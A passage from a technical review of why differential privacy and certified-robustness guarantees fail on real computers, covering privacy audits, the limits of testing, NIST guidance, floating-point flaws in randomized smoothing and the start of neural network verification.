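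The verified parts had markedly fewer faults, but the remaining faults clustered at the boundary of the proof, where a few hundred lines of code could undo a guarantee covering tens of thousands. A small boundary is easier to test, and Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs they found. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in its connecting layer.

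For ordinary reliability, the faults that a proof removes probably matter more than the ones that remain, because users benefit from each removal. Remaining faults are more serious for privacy, because an attacker can search for them, and a single fault between the data and the published answer can make the privacy loss infinite.

### The privacy failures one by one

Suppose the developers of each private system had completed a machine-checked proof that their code satisfied the stated guarantee. Whether it would have stopped the failure depends on where the fault was and what the proof modelled:

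| Failure | Would a proof have prevented it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Holes in Laplace and Gaussian noise | Prevented only if the model includes it | The inequality is true for real numbers and false for doubles |
| Hole-free noise added to a stored number | Prevented only if the model includes it | The final addition rounds |
| Fixed-point noise multiplied after sampling | Prevented only if the model includes it | The original proofs assumed infinite precision |
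| Faulty division in OpenDP's sampler | Prevented only if the model includes it | The proof must cover the outside library instead of assuming exact division |
| Rounding, reordering and overflow in sums | Prevented only if the model includes it | The textbook sensitivity is correct for exact sums |
| NaN and infinite values | Prevented only if the model includes it | Real numbers have no such values |
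| Global variables in an analyst's code | Prevented | One record can change the sum by more than the declared sensitivity |
| Pauses, rejected queries, budget checks and crashes | Prevented only if the model includes it | The specification must count them as outputs |
| Slow additions in Fuzz and visible cache use | Prevented only if the model includes it | The model needs the processor's real timing and cache behaviour |
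| Samplers that take longer to draw larger noise | Prevented only if the model includes it | The output probabilities are correct |
| Repeated timing of ElephantDP | Prevented only if the model includes it | The model needs running time and shutdowns before the counter update |
| Wrong sensitivity or noise scale in SmartNoise, Synthcity, diffprivlib and JAM | Prevented | The inequality is false even with exact arithmetic |
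| Epsilon spent twice and counted once in MOSTLY AI's engine | Prevented | The composition rule gives twice the reported total |
| Settings, categories or program steps taken from raw data | Prevented | The output depends on the data in ways that the noise does not hide |
| Conflicting neighbouring relations in diffprivlib | Prevented | A proof about the combined functions must use one relation, and one function then breaks its claim |
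| Shuffled batches analysed as Poisson subsampling | Prevented only if the model includes it | The proof must cover the code that forms the batches |
| Overstated epsilon in SmartNoise SQL | Not prevented | The real loss is below the reported one, so the privacy theorem is true |
| Predictable random seeds | Not prevented | The unpredictability of a physical source is an assumption |
| Unsafe options and misconfiguration | Not prevented | People can run a correct program with the wrong settings |

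The table may overstate what proofs would have prevented where the result depends on the model, because designers often leave out of the model the feature that later causes the leak. Fuzz's designers, for example, had thought hard about timing but still treated addition as taking constant time.

Even when a proof could prevent an error, someone has to write it. SampCert mainly verifies samplers and general rules, but the errors in Cebere and colleagues' audit were all outside the samplers. A verified discrete sampler would have blocked Mironov's attack, which stole a database through PINQ, but it would not have caught the error in SmartNoise's covariance function, which capped its data and then did not use the capped values. To catch that error, a developer would have to prove the function's sensitivity. With SampCert's composition rules, the developer does not have to prove anything about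 the noise again, but each new query still needs its own sensitivity proof.

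## How can a privacy guarantee be tested and properly stated?

A proof covers only what its model includes. A privacy audit runs the real program on a real machine, so it can detect a leak that nobody thought to model.

### From the definition to a test

In an audit of the hospital's program, let $S$ be the set of outputs for which the attacker guesses that Alice's record was there. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of runs with Alice whose output falls in $S$, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of runs without her whose output falls in $S$. If $x$ is the dataset with Alice and $x'$ the one without her, the definition gives

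$$\text{TPR} = \Pr[M(x) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(x') \in S] + \delta = e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \text{FPR} + \delta.$$

The definition holds for every set $S$, so this inequality holds for every attack, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Rearranging it turns a successful attack into a lower bound on epsilon:

$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \ln \frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}}.$$

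Suppose the attacker reports that Alice's data is present in 20% of the runs with it and 0.1% of the runs without it. The ratio is 200, so if delta is negligible, epsilon is at least $\ln 200$, about 5.3. A claimed epsilon of 1 is false, because it would allow a true positive rate of at most 0.27% at that false positive rate. The tester can also hold epsilon at 1 and calculate that delta would have to be at least 0.197, which is too large for a useful guarantee. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) describes both comparisons.

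This attacker misses Alice in most of the runs that include her, but is almost always right when it says she is present. If half the runs include Alice, its overall accuracy is only about 60%, below the 73% that an epsilon of 1 permits. A tester who looked only at overall accuracy would therefore fail to detect the violation.

A tester has to estimate both rates from a limited number of runs, which weakens the bound. With 1,000 runs on each dataset, the rates above correspond to 200 correct announcements and one false one. A single false announcement is poor evidence about the true rate, which could easily be several times higher. Testers commonly use Clopper-Pearson intervals, which give the range of rates compatible with an observed count. At 95% confidence for the two rates together, the true positive rate is at least 17.6% and the false positive rate is at most 0.56%, so the tester can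 claim only that epsilon is at least 3.5. With 100,000 runs on each dataset and the same observed rates, the bound rises to 5.1.

The number of runs also limits what a perfect attack can prove. If the attacker guesses correctly in all 2,000 runs, the false positive rate could still be as high as 0.37%, so the lower bound on the privacy loss is 5.6. A test of this size could not give a higher bound even for a program with infinite privacy loss.

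### An audit that refuted a published claim

*Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) audited the released code for Backpropagation Clipping, a method for training neural networks privately, and found an error. The method's designers included Near and Darais, who later wrote the NIST guidelines, so inexperience does not explain the error. A model trained with the method recognised handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy at a claimed epsilon of 0.21 and a delta of 0.00001, which Tramèr and colleagues describe as a 30-fold improvement on the state of the art.

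One dataset was MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images of digits. The other was MNIST plus one image with a wrong label and a checkerboard pattern in the corner. A model trained on this image tends to have a lower *loss* on it, meaning its prediction is closer to the given label. The attacker guessed that the image was in the training data whenever the loss was below 2.64.

The auditors trained 100,000 models on a dataset that included the image and 100,000 on one that did not. The loss was below the threshold for 4,922 models in the first group and 174 in the second, a ratio of about 28, which corresponds to an epsilon of 3.3. Even with confidence intervals strict enough to keep the chance of error below one in ten billion, the ratio was at least 16 and epsilon was above 2.79. The claimed epsilon permits a ratio of only 1.23. The auditors estimate that 1,000 models would have been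 enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence, which would have taken about eight hours on one graphics processor.

The audit showed that the claim was false but not why, so the auditors had to look for the mistake in the code. The program averaged the losses of 4,096 images at a time, which divided each image's contribution by 4,096, and then limited each contribution to 0.01. A single image could therefore still change the result by 0.01. But the code calculated the sensitivity as if the division came after the limit, which gave 0.01/4,096, or about 0.0000024, so it added 4,096 times too little noise.

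Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier programs with very similar mistakes. They suggest a simple check that the combined gradient of a batch is never larger than the batch size multiplied by the sensitivity. The published code failed this check. The designers accepted the finding and began adding the missing noise. With the correct sensitivity, the model was much less accurate, so at least part of the method's apparent advantage came from the bug.

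### Choosing the attack after seeing the results

Tramèr and colleagues used about 28,000 preliminary models to choose the odd image and the threshold, then discarded those models and measured the two rates on new ones. Many other auditors have tried several thresholds on one set of runs and reported the best result. If each threshold has a 5% chance of giving too high a bound, the best of 50 has a larger chance of doing so.

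*Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) recalculated the results of earlier audits. Without a correction for selection bias, the audits' lower bounds exceeded the proven upper bounds up to four times as often as the stated confidence allowed. Valid methods gave lower bounds 5% to 93% smaller. The problem had gone unnoticed because most audits find much less leakage than the theorem permits, so even an inflated bound usually stayed below the claimed epsilon. But an inflated bound can make a correct program look faulty, which matters if a regulator relies on the audit.

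One solution is to choose the threshold on half of the runs and measure the rates on the other half. Another is to keep all the runs and lower the error rate allowed for each confidence interval. With 50 thresholds, an error rate of 0.1% per interval keeps the overall error rate at or below 5%.

### Audits that need fewer runs

Training 200,000 models is feasible only for small ones, so much recent work tries to get more evidence out of each run.

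A *sequential audit* stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The one that González, Dulce Rubio and colleagues (2025), in *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy*, developed works like a series of bets against the claimed guarantee. The tester starts with a stake of 1. In each round $t$, the program runs once on each dataset and produces outputs $X_t$ and $Y_t$. A function $f$ gives each output a score between −1 and 1 and tries to score outputs from the first dataset higher. The stake then changes according to

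$$K_t = K_{t-1}\,\bigl(1 + \lambda\,[f(X_t) - f(Y_t) - \tau]\bigr),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the bet and $\tau$ is the largest average gap in scores that the claimed guarantee permits. For an epsilon of 1 and a delta of zero, $\tau$ is about 0.65. If the claim is true, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the test continues. The tester can therefore check the stake after every round without inflating the result. The scoring function improves as outputs arrive.

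In their experiments, this cut the samples needed to detect a violation from 50,000 to a few hundred. It also detected faulty private training before one training run had finished. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) reports similar reductions on six mechanisms known to be faulty, including two wrong versions of Laplace noise for averages. However, a program can violate differential privacy and still keep the average gap in scores below $\tau$, for example by publishing a patient's full record once in a million runs. González and colleagues also assume that someone has already chosen the two datasets.

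A *one-run audit* trains a single model. The tester prepares many unusual records, called canaries, and tosses a coin to decide whether each one goes into the training data. An attacker then guesses which canaries the model has seen, so each canary serves as a separate trial. Earlier versions reduced the evidence about each canary to a yes-or-no guess. In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead add up the signals that the canaries leave during training. The sum approximately follows a normal distribution, and using it gives tighter lower bounds from one run. Some "zero-run" audits do no extra training and compare the model's behaviour on its training data with its behaviour on unseen data.

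These savings can make the result much weaker. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) reports one-run audits of an image classifier. When the proven epsilon was 1, every type of canary gave a lower bound on epsilon close to zero. When it was 10, the paper's own canaries still gave average lower bounds below 1. If a developer had mistakenly labelled the program with a proven epsilon of 10 as "epsilon = 1", the audit would often have failed to expose the error.

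Audits with stronger attackers get much closer to the proven epsilon. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* notes that they can come within about 30% of it if the attacker controls the gradient that one record contributes. A low audited bound may therefore reflect a weak attack more than a private program. The same paper proposes using the audited bound as a measure of "empirical privacy" when designing algorithms, partly because strong provable guarantees have reduced accuracy so much. This could help researchers compare methods under one fixed set of attacks, but a developer could also lower the bound with a program that defeats only those attacks.

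### What testing cannot establish

An audit that finds no violation does not confirm the claimed epsilon, because a different attack might find one. Suppose a tester tries to distinguish counts of 0 and 1 after Mironov's leaky Laplace noise is added with a nominal epsilon of 1. Guessing whichever count is closer to the published answer is right about 70% of the time, which is below the 73% that the guarantee permits, so this attack would reveal no violation. If the tester instead checked which double-precision numbers each count can produce, they would refute the claim within a few runs.

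Large programs are particularly hard to test from the outside. Kifer and colleagues warn that a test of a two-stage calculation is less likely to find a bug that affects only the first stage. They also recommend keeping the privacy code separate from the slow code that fetches data, because such tests can need millions of runs. An audit of a whole program also does not show where the error is, which is one reason Cebere and colleagues developed their record-and-replay test.

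There is also a mathematical limit. Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, asked how many runs a tester needs to verify a program whose code they cannot see. For pure differential privacy, where delta is zero, they proved that no finite number is enough. Their proof compares two programs that almost always publish the same harmless answer. Both occasionally publish a rare one, with these probabilities (the numbers here use a claimed epsilon of 1):

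| Program | Rare answer without Alice | Rare answer with Alice | Real epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | $e^{-21}$, about 1 in 1.3 billion | $e^{-20}$, about 1 in 485 million | 1 |
| Not private | $e^{-21}$, about 1 in 1.3 billion | $e^{-40}$, about 1 in 235 quadrillion | 19 |

If a tester runs either program a million times on each dataset, the chance of seeing the rare answer even once is below 0.3%, so the two programs will almost certainly look identical. Billions of runs might reveal the difference, but a program could be written to give the rare answer even less often, so no fixed number of runs works for every program.

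*On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (2022) extends this result to procedures designed only to disprove the guarantee. This is compatible with the success of Tramèr and colleagues, because a test can catch many violations even though no test is guaranteed to catch every one.

A positive delta makes verification possible in principle, because the tester can ignore sufficiently rare failures. But detecting an excess about as large as delta takes roughly $1/\delta^2$ runs on each dataset. Gilbert and McMillan consider a delta of about $10^{-8}$ typical, which would require about $10^{16}$ runs, or more than 300 years at a million runs per second.

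They also proved that verifying privacy is at least as hard as breaking it. Suppose a test needs $r$ runs per dataset to tell private programs from clearly non-private ones. Suppose also that an attacker can run one of the non-private programs and has $r$ outputs from it, but doesn't know whether they came from the dataset with Alice or the one without her. The attacker generates $r$ more outputs from the dataset with Alice and gives both batches to the test. The test will probably accept them if they came from the same dataset, because they then look perfectly private, and reject them if they didn't, so the attacker can probably tell which dataset produced the original $r$ outputs. A strong guarantee is supposed to make such attacks require a great many outputs, so a test that can enforce it must require a great many runs.

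Gilbert and McMillan conclude that either the tester must accept a weaker guarantee or the program's owner must disclose more. Even an untrusted description of the output probabilities can reduce the number of runs the tester needs, because checking a stated distribution is often easier than estimating an unknown one.

### What NIST asks evaluators to check

The guidelines by Near and Darais arrange the parts of a guarantee in a pyramid. Epsilon and the *unit of privacy*, which defines what counts as one individual's data, are at the top. Below them are the correctness of the algorithms, side channels, security and access control. The lowest levels cover who may ask which questions, who must be trusted, and whether the organisation needs to collect the data at all. Each part depends on those below it, so an evaluator has to examine them all. NIST made the draft's language more precise in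 the final version but kept the pyramid and the list of privacy hazards.

The unit of privacy can matter more than epsilon. Suppose the hospital publishes its number of visits for a certain illness and defines neighbouring datasets as differing by one visit. If epsilon is 1 per visit, it can be as high as 20 for a patient who came 20 times. Near and Darais therefore warn against comparing epsilons that refer to different units or come with different deltas.

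The 2023 draft explains that small noise can vanish when a program adds it to a very large number. For example, double-precision numbers near $10^{16}$ are 2 apart, so adding 0.7 changes nothing. The draft also warns that a query's running time can leak information when analysts write their own queries, and it describes a query that divides by zero only if the target's record is present, so the database's error message reveals that the record is there.

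Near and Darais advise organisations to use existing, well-tested libraries. This is good advice for noise functions, which are easy to get wrong, but Cebere and colleagues found their violations in ready-made libraries, so an evaluator still needs to check the particular function and version.

Few patients could evaluate all this for themselves. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on European anonymisation guidelines, notes that NIST suggests using the attacker's two error rates to interpret and compare guarantees. The 2023 NIST draft also calls for a standard with several levels of protection, software audits and certification that non-experts could rely on. In September 2025 NIST published a draft report on a community-run registry of differential privacy deployments.

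### One noisy count, stated in full

For its count of patients with a diagnosis, the hospital could simply announce "epsilon = 1". A full claim might read like this invented example:

> At 09:00 on 1 July 2026 the hospital will publish its count of patients with the diagnosis, plus noise, as one whole number. It will publish nothing else from these records. Neighbouring datasets differ by the addition or removal of one patient and all of that patient's records. Epsilon is 1, and delta is $10^{-12}$ to allow for the chance that the program is still drawing its noise at 09:00. The program counts each patient once, using 64-bit integers and a check for overflow. It adds discrete Laplace noise with a scale of 1, drawn using exact integer arithmetic and no floating point. The random bits come from a cryptographic generator with a fresh seed from the processor and the operating system. The hospital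 assumes that nobody with realistic computing power can predict them. The guarantee covers observers who know every other patient's record and see the published number and the time of publication. It does not cover anyone who can access the server, time the program or read its memory. It applies to version 2.3.1 of the program, with the compiler, libraries and processor listed in its release file.

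Much weaker systems could also carry the label "epsilon = 1". The label would stay the same if the hospital counted visits instead of patients, if it used a version of OpenDP from before the division repair of March 2026, or if someone replaced a good random-number generator with a poor one. *Empirical Analysis of Randomness Quality in Differential Privacy Mechanisms* isolates the generator's effect by changing only the source of randomness and keeping the privacy budget and queries fixed.

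Whether a privacy claim is true can depend on which observers it covers. Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026) found side channels in their own Confidential Federated Compute platform that an insider could use to get around differential privacy. That finding rules out a claim that covers insiders, but a claim limited to people who see only the published results could still be true.

The full claim may still be false, but it gives a tester more to check than "epsilon = 1", which sets only an upper limit on the attacker's success. Because the full claim also specifies the noise, the tester can calculate how a correct program should behave. If the true count is either 10 or 11, and the tester guesses 11 whenever the published number is at least 11, the true positive rate should be 73.1% and the false positive rate 26.9%. Their ratio is exactly $e$, the most that the guarantee permits apart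 from its tiny delta. If the measured rates are higher or lower than these by more than chance would explain, the program is not adding the noise that the hospital described.

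## Does added noise certify a classifier on real computers?

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture a label, such as "stop sign". An attacker can often change the label by altering the picture too slightly for people to notice. Researchers call these altered pictures *adversarial examples*. Many defences stopped the known attacks and then failed against new ones, so some researchers turned to proofs. *Certified robustness* is a proof that a classifier gives the same label to every input within a stated distance of a given input. That distance is the *certified radius*.

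For images, the distance is usually the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, each measured on a scale from 0 to 1. A distance of 1 allows an attacker to change one value by all 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 values by 8 levels each (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

One widely used kind of certificate comes from differential privacy and also relies on adding noise, so it helps show whether the arithmetic failures are specific to privacy.

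### Pixels as records

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) noticed in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* that a robust classifier needs much the same property as a private mechanism, with an image in place of the dataset and pixels in place of records. Their system, PixelDP, adds Laplace or Gaussian noise to the image or to an early layer of the neural network. Two images count as neighbours if the distance between them is within a chosen limit. Everything the network does after the noise is added is post-processing, so the guarantee applies to the final label regardless of the network's size.

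Let $A_k(x)$ be the score, between 0 and 1, that the noisy network gives label $k$ on image $x$, and let $\mathbb{E}$ be the average over the noise. If the network is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private for neighbouring images, label $k$ stays on top for every neighbour of $x$ when

$$\mathbb{E}(A_k(x)) \;>\; e^{2\varepsilon} \max_{i \neq k} \mathbb{E}(A_i(x)) + (1 + e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta.$$

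The left side is the winning label's average score, and the maximum on the right is the runner-up's average score. Moving to a neighbouring image can divide the winning score by up to $e^{\varepsilon}$ and multiply the runner-up's by up to $e^{\varepsilon}$, so the winning score must be at least $e^{2\varepsilon}$ times the runner-up's. The last term covers delta, which can further lower the winning score and raise the runner-up's.

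For example, if epsilon is 0.5, delta is 0.01 and the strongest rival scores 0.2, the winner needs more than 0.57. A winner with 0.7 passes, because an attacker can push its score no lower than 0.42 and the rival's no higher than 0.34.

Delta is less dangerous here than in privacy, where it can mean that a full record is exposed. In PixelDP, a delta of 0.01 shifts an average score by about 0.01, which the certification condition already allows for. The certificate can still be wrong by chance, but only because the program estimates the averages from a limited number of noisy runs.

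Lecuyer and colleagues used PixelDP to certify a large network on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. For 60% of the test images, the label was correct and certified against changes of up to 0.1. The noise reduced ordinary accuracy by 8.5 percentage points.

### A vote over noisy copies

Cohen and colleagues kept the noise but replaced the privacy inequality with a sharper argument. In *randomized smoothing*, a program makes many copies of an image and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every colour value. It runs an ordinary classifier, the *base classifier*, on each copy and returns the most common label. If the winning label has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has probability $p_B$, no change smaller than

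$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the result of the vote. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. With $\sigma$ at 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is $0.25 \times 2.56 = 0.64$.

The proof treats the classifier as a test, much like the attacker in a privacy audit. Suppose the base classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies of one image "cat", but less than half the copies of another. Someone could then use it to guess which image a noisy copy came from, with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate below 50%. With Gaussian noise, no test can do this unless the images are more than 1.28 standard deviations apart, which is 0.64 here. The proof doesn't depend on how the base classifier works, so it applies to networks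 far too large to analyse.

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for such a network. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to pick the likely top class and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on its probability, with a 0.1% chance of error. Even if the network assigns all 100,000 copies to that class, the radius cannot exceed about $3.8\sigma$. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for 50,000 images at more than 1,500 GPU hours.

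For everyday predictions, a program can take a smaller vote, abstaining if the result is too close. An attacker working just inside the certified radius can't change the label in the ideal vote, but may be able to force the program to abstain.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The certificate rests on four assumptions about the program:

- The noise follows a Gaussian distribution exactly.
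- Images and noise are real numbers, so adding them loses no digits.
- Each noisy copy gets its own independent noise.
- The base classifier computes the same function every time.

*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives a simple example of what happens without the last assumption. A classifier that returns 0 on its first million calls and 1 afterwards would get a large certified radius for 0 and then change its answer. Haeberlen and colleagues' state attack on private databases worked similarly.

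Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, attacked the noise instead. One bit in each 64-bit number from NumPy's random-number generator sets the sign of the noise, and they altered the generator so that this bit always made the noise positive. In a test on 500 small photographs from CIFAR-10, this more than doubled the certified radius for 18% of the images whose label stayed the same. NIST's randomness tests, at their default settings, did not detect the change.

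The largest overstatement was by a factor of 81. The harm is smaller than this factor suggests, because the largest possible radius in this test was about 0.8, so that image's original radius must have been below 0.01. The attack also requires control of the victim's generator. But doubling a radius matters in practice. Cohen and colleagues found adversarial examples for 53% of images when they searched up to twice the certified radius.

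### Recognising an image through the noise

Voráček and Hein showed that smoothing can fail even when nobody has tampered with the noise. Their base classifier checks whether a noisy value $x$ could have come from a particular original value $a$. It subtracts $a$, adds it back and answers 1 if the result is exactly $x$:

$$F_a(x) = 1 \quad \text{if } (x - a) + a = x, \text{ and 0 otherwise.}$$

With real numbers, the classifier always answers 1. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant binary digits, and let $a$ be 1. Adding noise of 0.3125 to 1 gives 1.3125, which rounds to 1.25. Subtracting 1 gives 0.25, and adding it back gives 1.25 again, so the classifier answers 1. If the original value is 0, the same noise gives 0.3125. Subtracting 1 gives −0.6875, which rounds to −0.75, and adding 1 gives 0.25. Because of rounding, this no longer equals 0.3125, so the classifier answers 0.

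In double precision, with $a = 210/255$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the classifier returned 1 on nearly all of 100,000 noisy copies of $a$ but on only 46% of the noisy copies of 0. The majority output therefore changes between $a$ and 0, which are 0.82 apart. The standard procedure nevertheless certified a radius of 1.9 around $a$, or 1.26 with a more cautious statistical bound.

An image gives a classifier many more chances to detect such differences. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a classifier can check all of them and answer 1 only if every value passes. Voráček and Hein took each test image and raised 512 randomly chosen values by one brightness level, which moved the image a total distance of less than 0.09. The original image had a certified radius of 3.8 with $\sigma$ at 1, but the classifier answered 1 for at most 20% of the noisy copies of the altered image.

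They then sorted 1,000 test images into two classes and built a classifier that had memorised them. Smoothing certified the correct label for all 1,000 with a radius of 3. Yet one fixed pattern of changes for each class, with a size below 1, altered the label of every image. Each pattern moves one colour value by 240 levels and all the others by one level. The one-level changes stop the classifier from recognising the image, so it falls back on a crude rule based only on the value that moved 240 levels.

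Voráček and Hein built this classifier deliberately, but it needs only standard network layers. They compare the danger to the diesel scandal, in which car makers detected emissions tests and cheated on them. A company that knew the test images could add such a recogniser to an ordinary network and obtain excellent certificates, while the network behaved normally on all other images.

### From private counts to false certificates

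The failure follows the attack on the lowest digits of private answers quite closely:

| Step | Mironov's attack on a private count | Voráček and Hein's false certificates |
|---|---|---|
| What the theorem needs | Noisy answers from neighbouring datasets overlap | Noisy copies of nearby images overlap |
| What rounding does | Some answers can come from only one dataset | Some noisy copies can come from only one image |
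| How to detect this | Run the sampling formula backwards | Subtract the original value and add it back |
| Who detects it | An attacker who reads the published answer | The base classifier |
| How a small leak grows | The attacker repeats the query | The classifier checks thousands of values at once |
| What goes wrong | The attacker recovers a database | The label changes inside the certified radius |

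Mironov also exploited holes in the Laplace noise, but Voráček and Hein needed only the rounding in the final addition, so their construction would have worked even with perfect Gaussian noise. In that respect it is closer to Haney and colleagues' attack on libraries that had already filled the holes.

The most important difference is that any attacker who sees a private answer can exploit the lost digits, while a smoothing certificate becomes false only if the base classifier itself reacts to them. An ordinary network is unlikely to learn to do this, so most existing certificates are probably true. But the theorem is strong because it covers every possible classifier, and that general claim is false on a computer.

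The evidence that rounding attacks work on ordinary smoothed networks is weak. *Getting A-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) reports a success rate of up to 21.11% on handwritten digits, with a nominal failure probability of 0.1%. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this. They object that the attack seems to have counted any lost majority vote as a success, even a narrow loss that could be due to chance. The attack also tried many candidate images, so it was likely to find one that succeeded by chance, as in the uncorrected privacy audits.

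### Drawing the rounded noise directly

Voráček and Hein's repair adds noise in whole numbers instead of floating-point values, which is possible because digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Before certifying anything, the program uses high-precision arithmetic to calculate how likely Gaussian noise is to round to each whole-number level. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, the noise rounds to zero about 0.3% of the time. The program assigns each level a matching share of the 64-bit integers, draws a random integer and looks up its level. It then adds this level to the colour value using integer arithmetic and limits the result to a fixed range.

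The noisy image now has the same distribution as if the program had added real Gaussian noise and then rounded, apart from a tiny error at the boundaries between levels. The rounding counts as part of the base classifier, which may be any function, so the original theorem applies. If an integer falls on a boundary, the program can count that copy as a vote against the winning label. Haney and colleagues' interval refining also draws the noisy result directly.

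The repair costs almost nothing if the program reuses the same noise for all images. The average time per image was:

| Images | Standard smoothing | Repair with reused noise | Repair with new noise each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100,000 copies | 9.82 s | 9.87 s | 31.70 s |
| ImageNet, 10,000 copies | 8.65 s | 8.67 s | 129 s |

Reusing noise leaves the error rate of each certificate unchanged, but several certificates may be wrong together. The repair barely changed accuracy. In one test with $\sigma$ at 0.25, 60.2% of images had a correct label and a radius of at least 0.5 before the repair, and 60.0% did after it. In the example with the false radius of 1.26, the repaired program certified a radius of 0.6, which is less than the distance of 0.82 to the other label.

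Voráček and Hein say their only assumption is a fair coin, but the base classifier must also behave the same way on every call. Their experiments used PyTorch's ordinary random integers, so a tampered generator could still produce false certificates. Rounding inside the network is harmless if the same input always produces the same errors. Verifiers that use no noise lack this protection, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) examines how rounding can make their certificates false.

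Lower precision makes the original problem worse. Rounding errors are around $10^{-8}$ in 32-bit arithmetic and $10^{-4}$ in 16-bit arithmetic. Voráček and Hein considered a simpler repair, which adds noise as usual and then rounds the noisy image to steps of about 0.01. In 32-bit arithmetic, errors could change about one rounded value in a million, which would affect roughly 14% of noisy copies of ImageNet images. In 16-bit arithmetic, they could change about one in a hundred, so nearly every copy would contain a changed value.

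Lin, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks*, avoid floating point altogether and report that certification runs four to five times as fast. However, Voráček and Hein could not verify a step in the proof that treats two different probabilities as equal.

Little published work since then seems to address smoothing in low precision. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) bounds the numerical error in computing the radius, but the program computes the radius after it has generated the noise and counted the votes.

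### Votes that the program throws away

AuditVotes, a released method from 2026, has also produced false certificates for an ordinary network, but the cause was a mistake in the mathematics. The method discards noisy copies on which the base classifier is not confident, then puts the winner's share of the remaining votes into the usual formula. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) explains the error with a simple case. If the program discards nine copies in ten and the winner gets 90% of the rest, the formula receives 0.9, but the chance that a noisy copy both survives and votes for the winner is only 0.09. The theorem limits how fast this chance can change as the image changes, but not how fast the winner's share of the remaining votes can change, because the share of discarded copies changes too.

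Khilji and colleagues chose 128 images without looking at the model's output and searched near each one for an input that received a different label. For 12 of the images, they confirmed with fresh noise that the label changed inside the stated radius. This is much stronger evidence of a practical problem than the floating-point examples, although we can't infer from it how common false certificates are across the whole dataset.

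The correct calculation counts discarded copies in the total and needs no extra runs of the network. With it, the share of CIFAR-10 images correctly labeled and certified at a radius of 0.5 fell from 60% to 32%. Smoothing without any filter reached 39%, so the filter's apparent benefit came entirely from the error. Like most of the errors in Cebere and colleagues' audit, this one was outside the code that draws the noise.

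### Changes outside the radius

A sound certificate covers only changes that are small in the chosen distance, and many changes that look minor to people are large by that measure. Raising every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 10% of the full range moves the image a distance of 5.5. Putting a white sticker of 5 by 5 pixels on a black area moves it 8.7. With $\sigma$ at 1 and 100,000 noisy copies, smoothing cannot certify a distance greater than 3.8. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) adds that such certificates are unlikely to cover rotating or shifting the picture.

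The protection a given radius offers also depends on how distance is measured. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the same amount, a radius of 0.64 protects against changes of less than three brightness levels per value.

A certificate also doesn't show that the label is right. A classifier that calls every picture a stop sign would get the largest possible radius on all of them. If an attacker has altered a picture before the program certifies it, the certificate may protect the wrong label. Cullen and colleagues therefore warn that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security" if users take them for general protection. They acknowledge the objection that partial protection is still an improvement, but fear that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other defences. Attackers with access to certificates can also use them to search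 only outside the certified region.

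## Do verified neural networks keep their guarantees once deployed?

Unlike randomized smoothing, which treats the classifier as a black box, *network verifiers* use a network's weights to calculate what it can output for every input in a region. They add no noise, so faults in a sampler cannot affect them. But most of their proofs are about a network that computes with real numbers, and the deployed network rounds the result of almost every operation.

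### Bounding all the outputs in a region

A simple neural network is a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and, except in the last layer, replaces negative sums with zero. Suppose a very small network takes a single number $x$ and computes

$$a = \max(0,\, 2x), \qquad b = \max(0,\, x + 1), \qquad m = 1.5 + a - b.$$

Here $m$ is the *margin*, the score for "stop sign" minus the score for the only other label, so the network answers "stop sign" whenever $m$ is positive. A verifier has to show that $m$ is positive for every $x$ from 0 to 1.

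The easiest method carries a range of values through each layer. On this region $a$ lies between 0 and 2, and $b$ between 1 and 2, so the method bounds the margin between −0.5 and 2.5. Because this range includes negative values, it doesn't prove that the margin is always positive. The −0.5 comes from combining the smallest $a$ with the largest $b$, but no single $x$ produces both. The true margin is $0.5 + x$, which is never below 0.5 on this region. If the verifier cuts the region into four equal pieces and bounds each one separately, the lowest bound rises to 0.25, and the proof succeeds.

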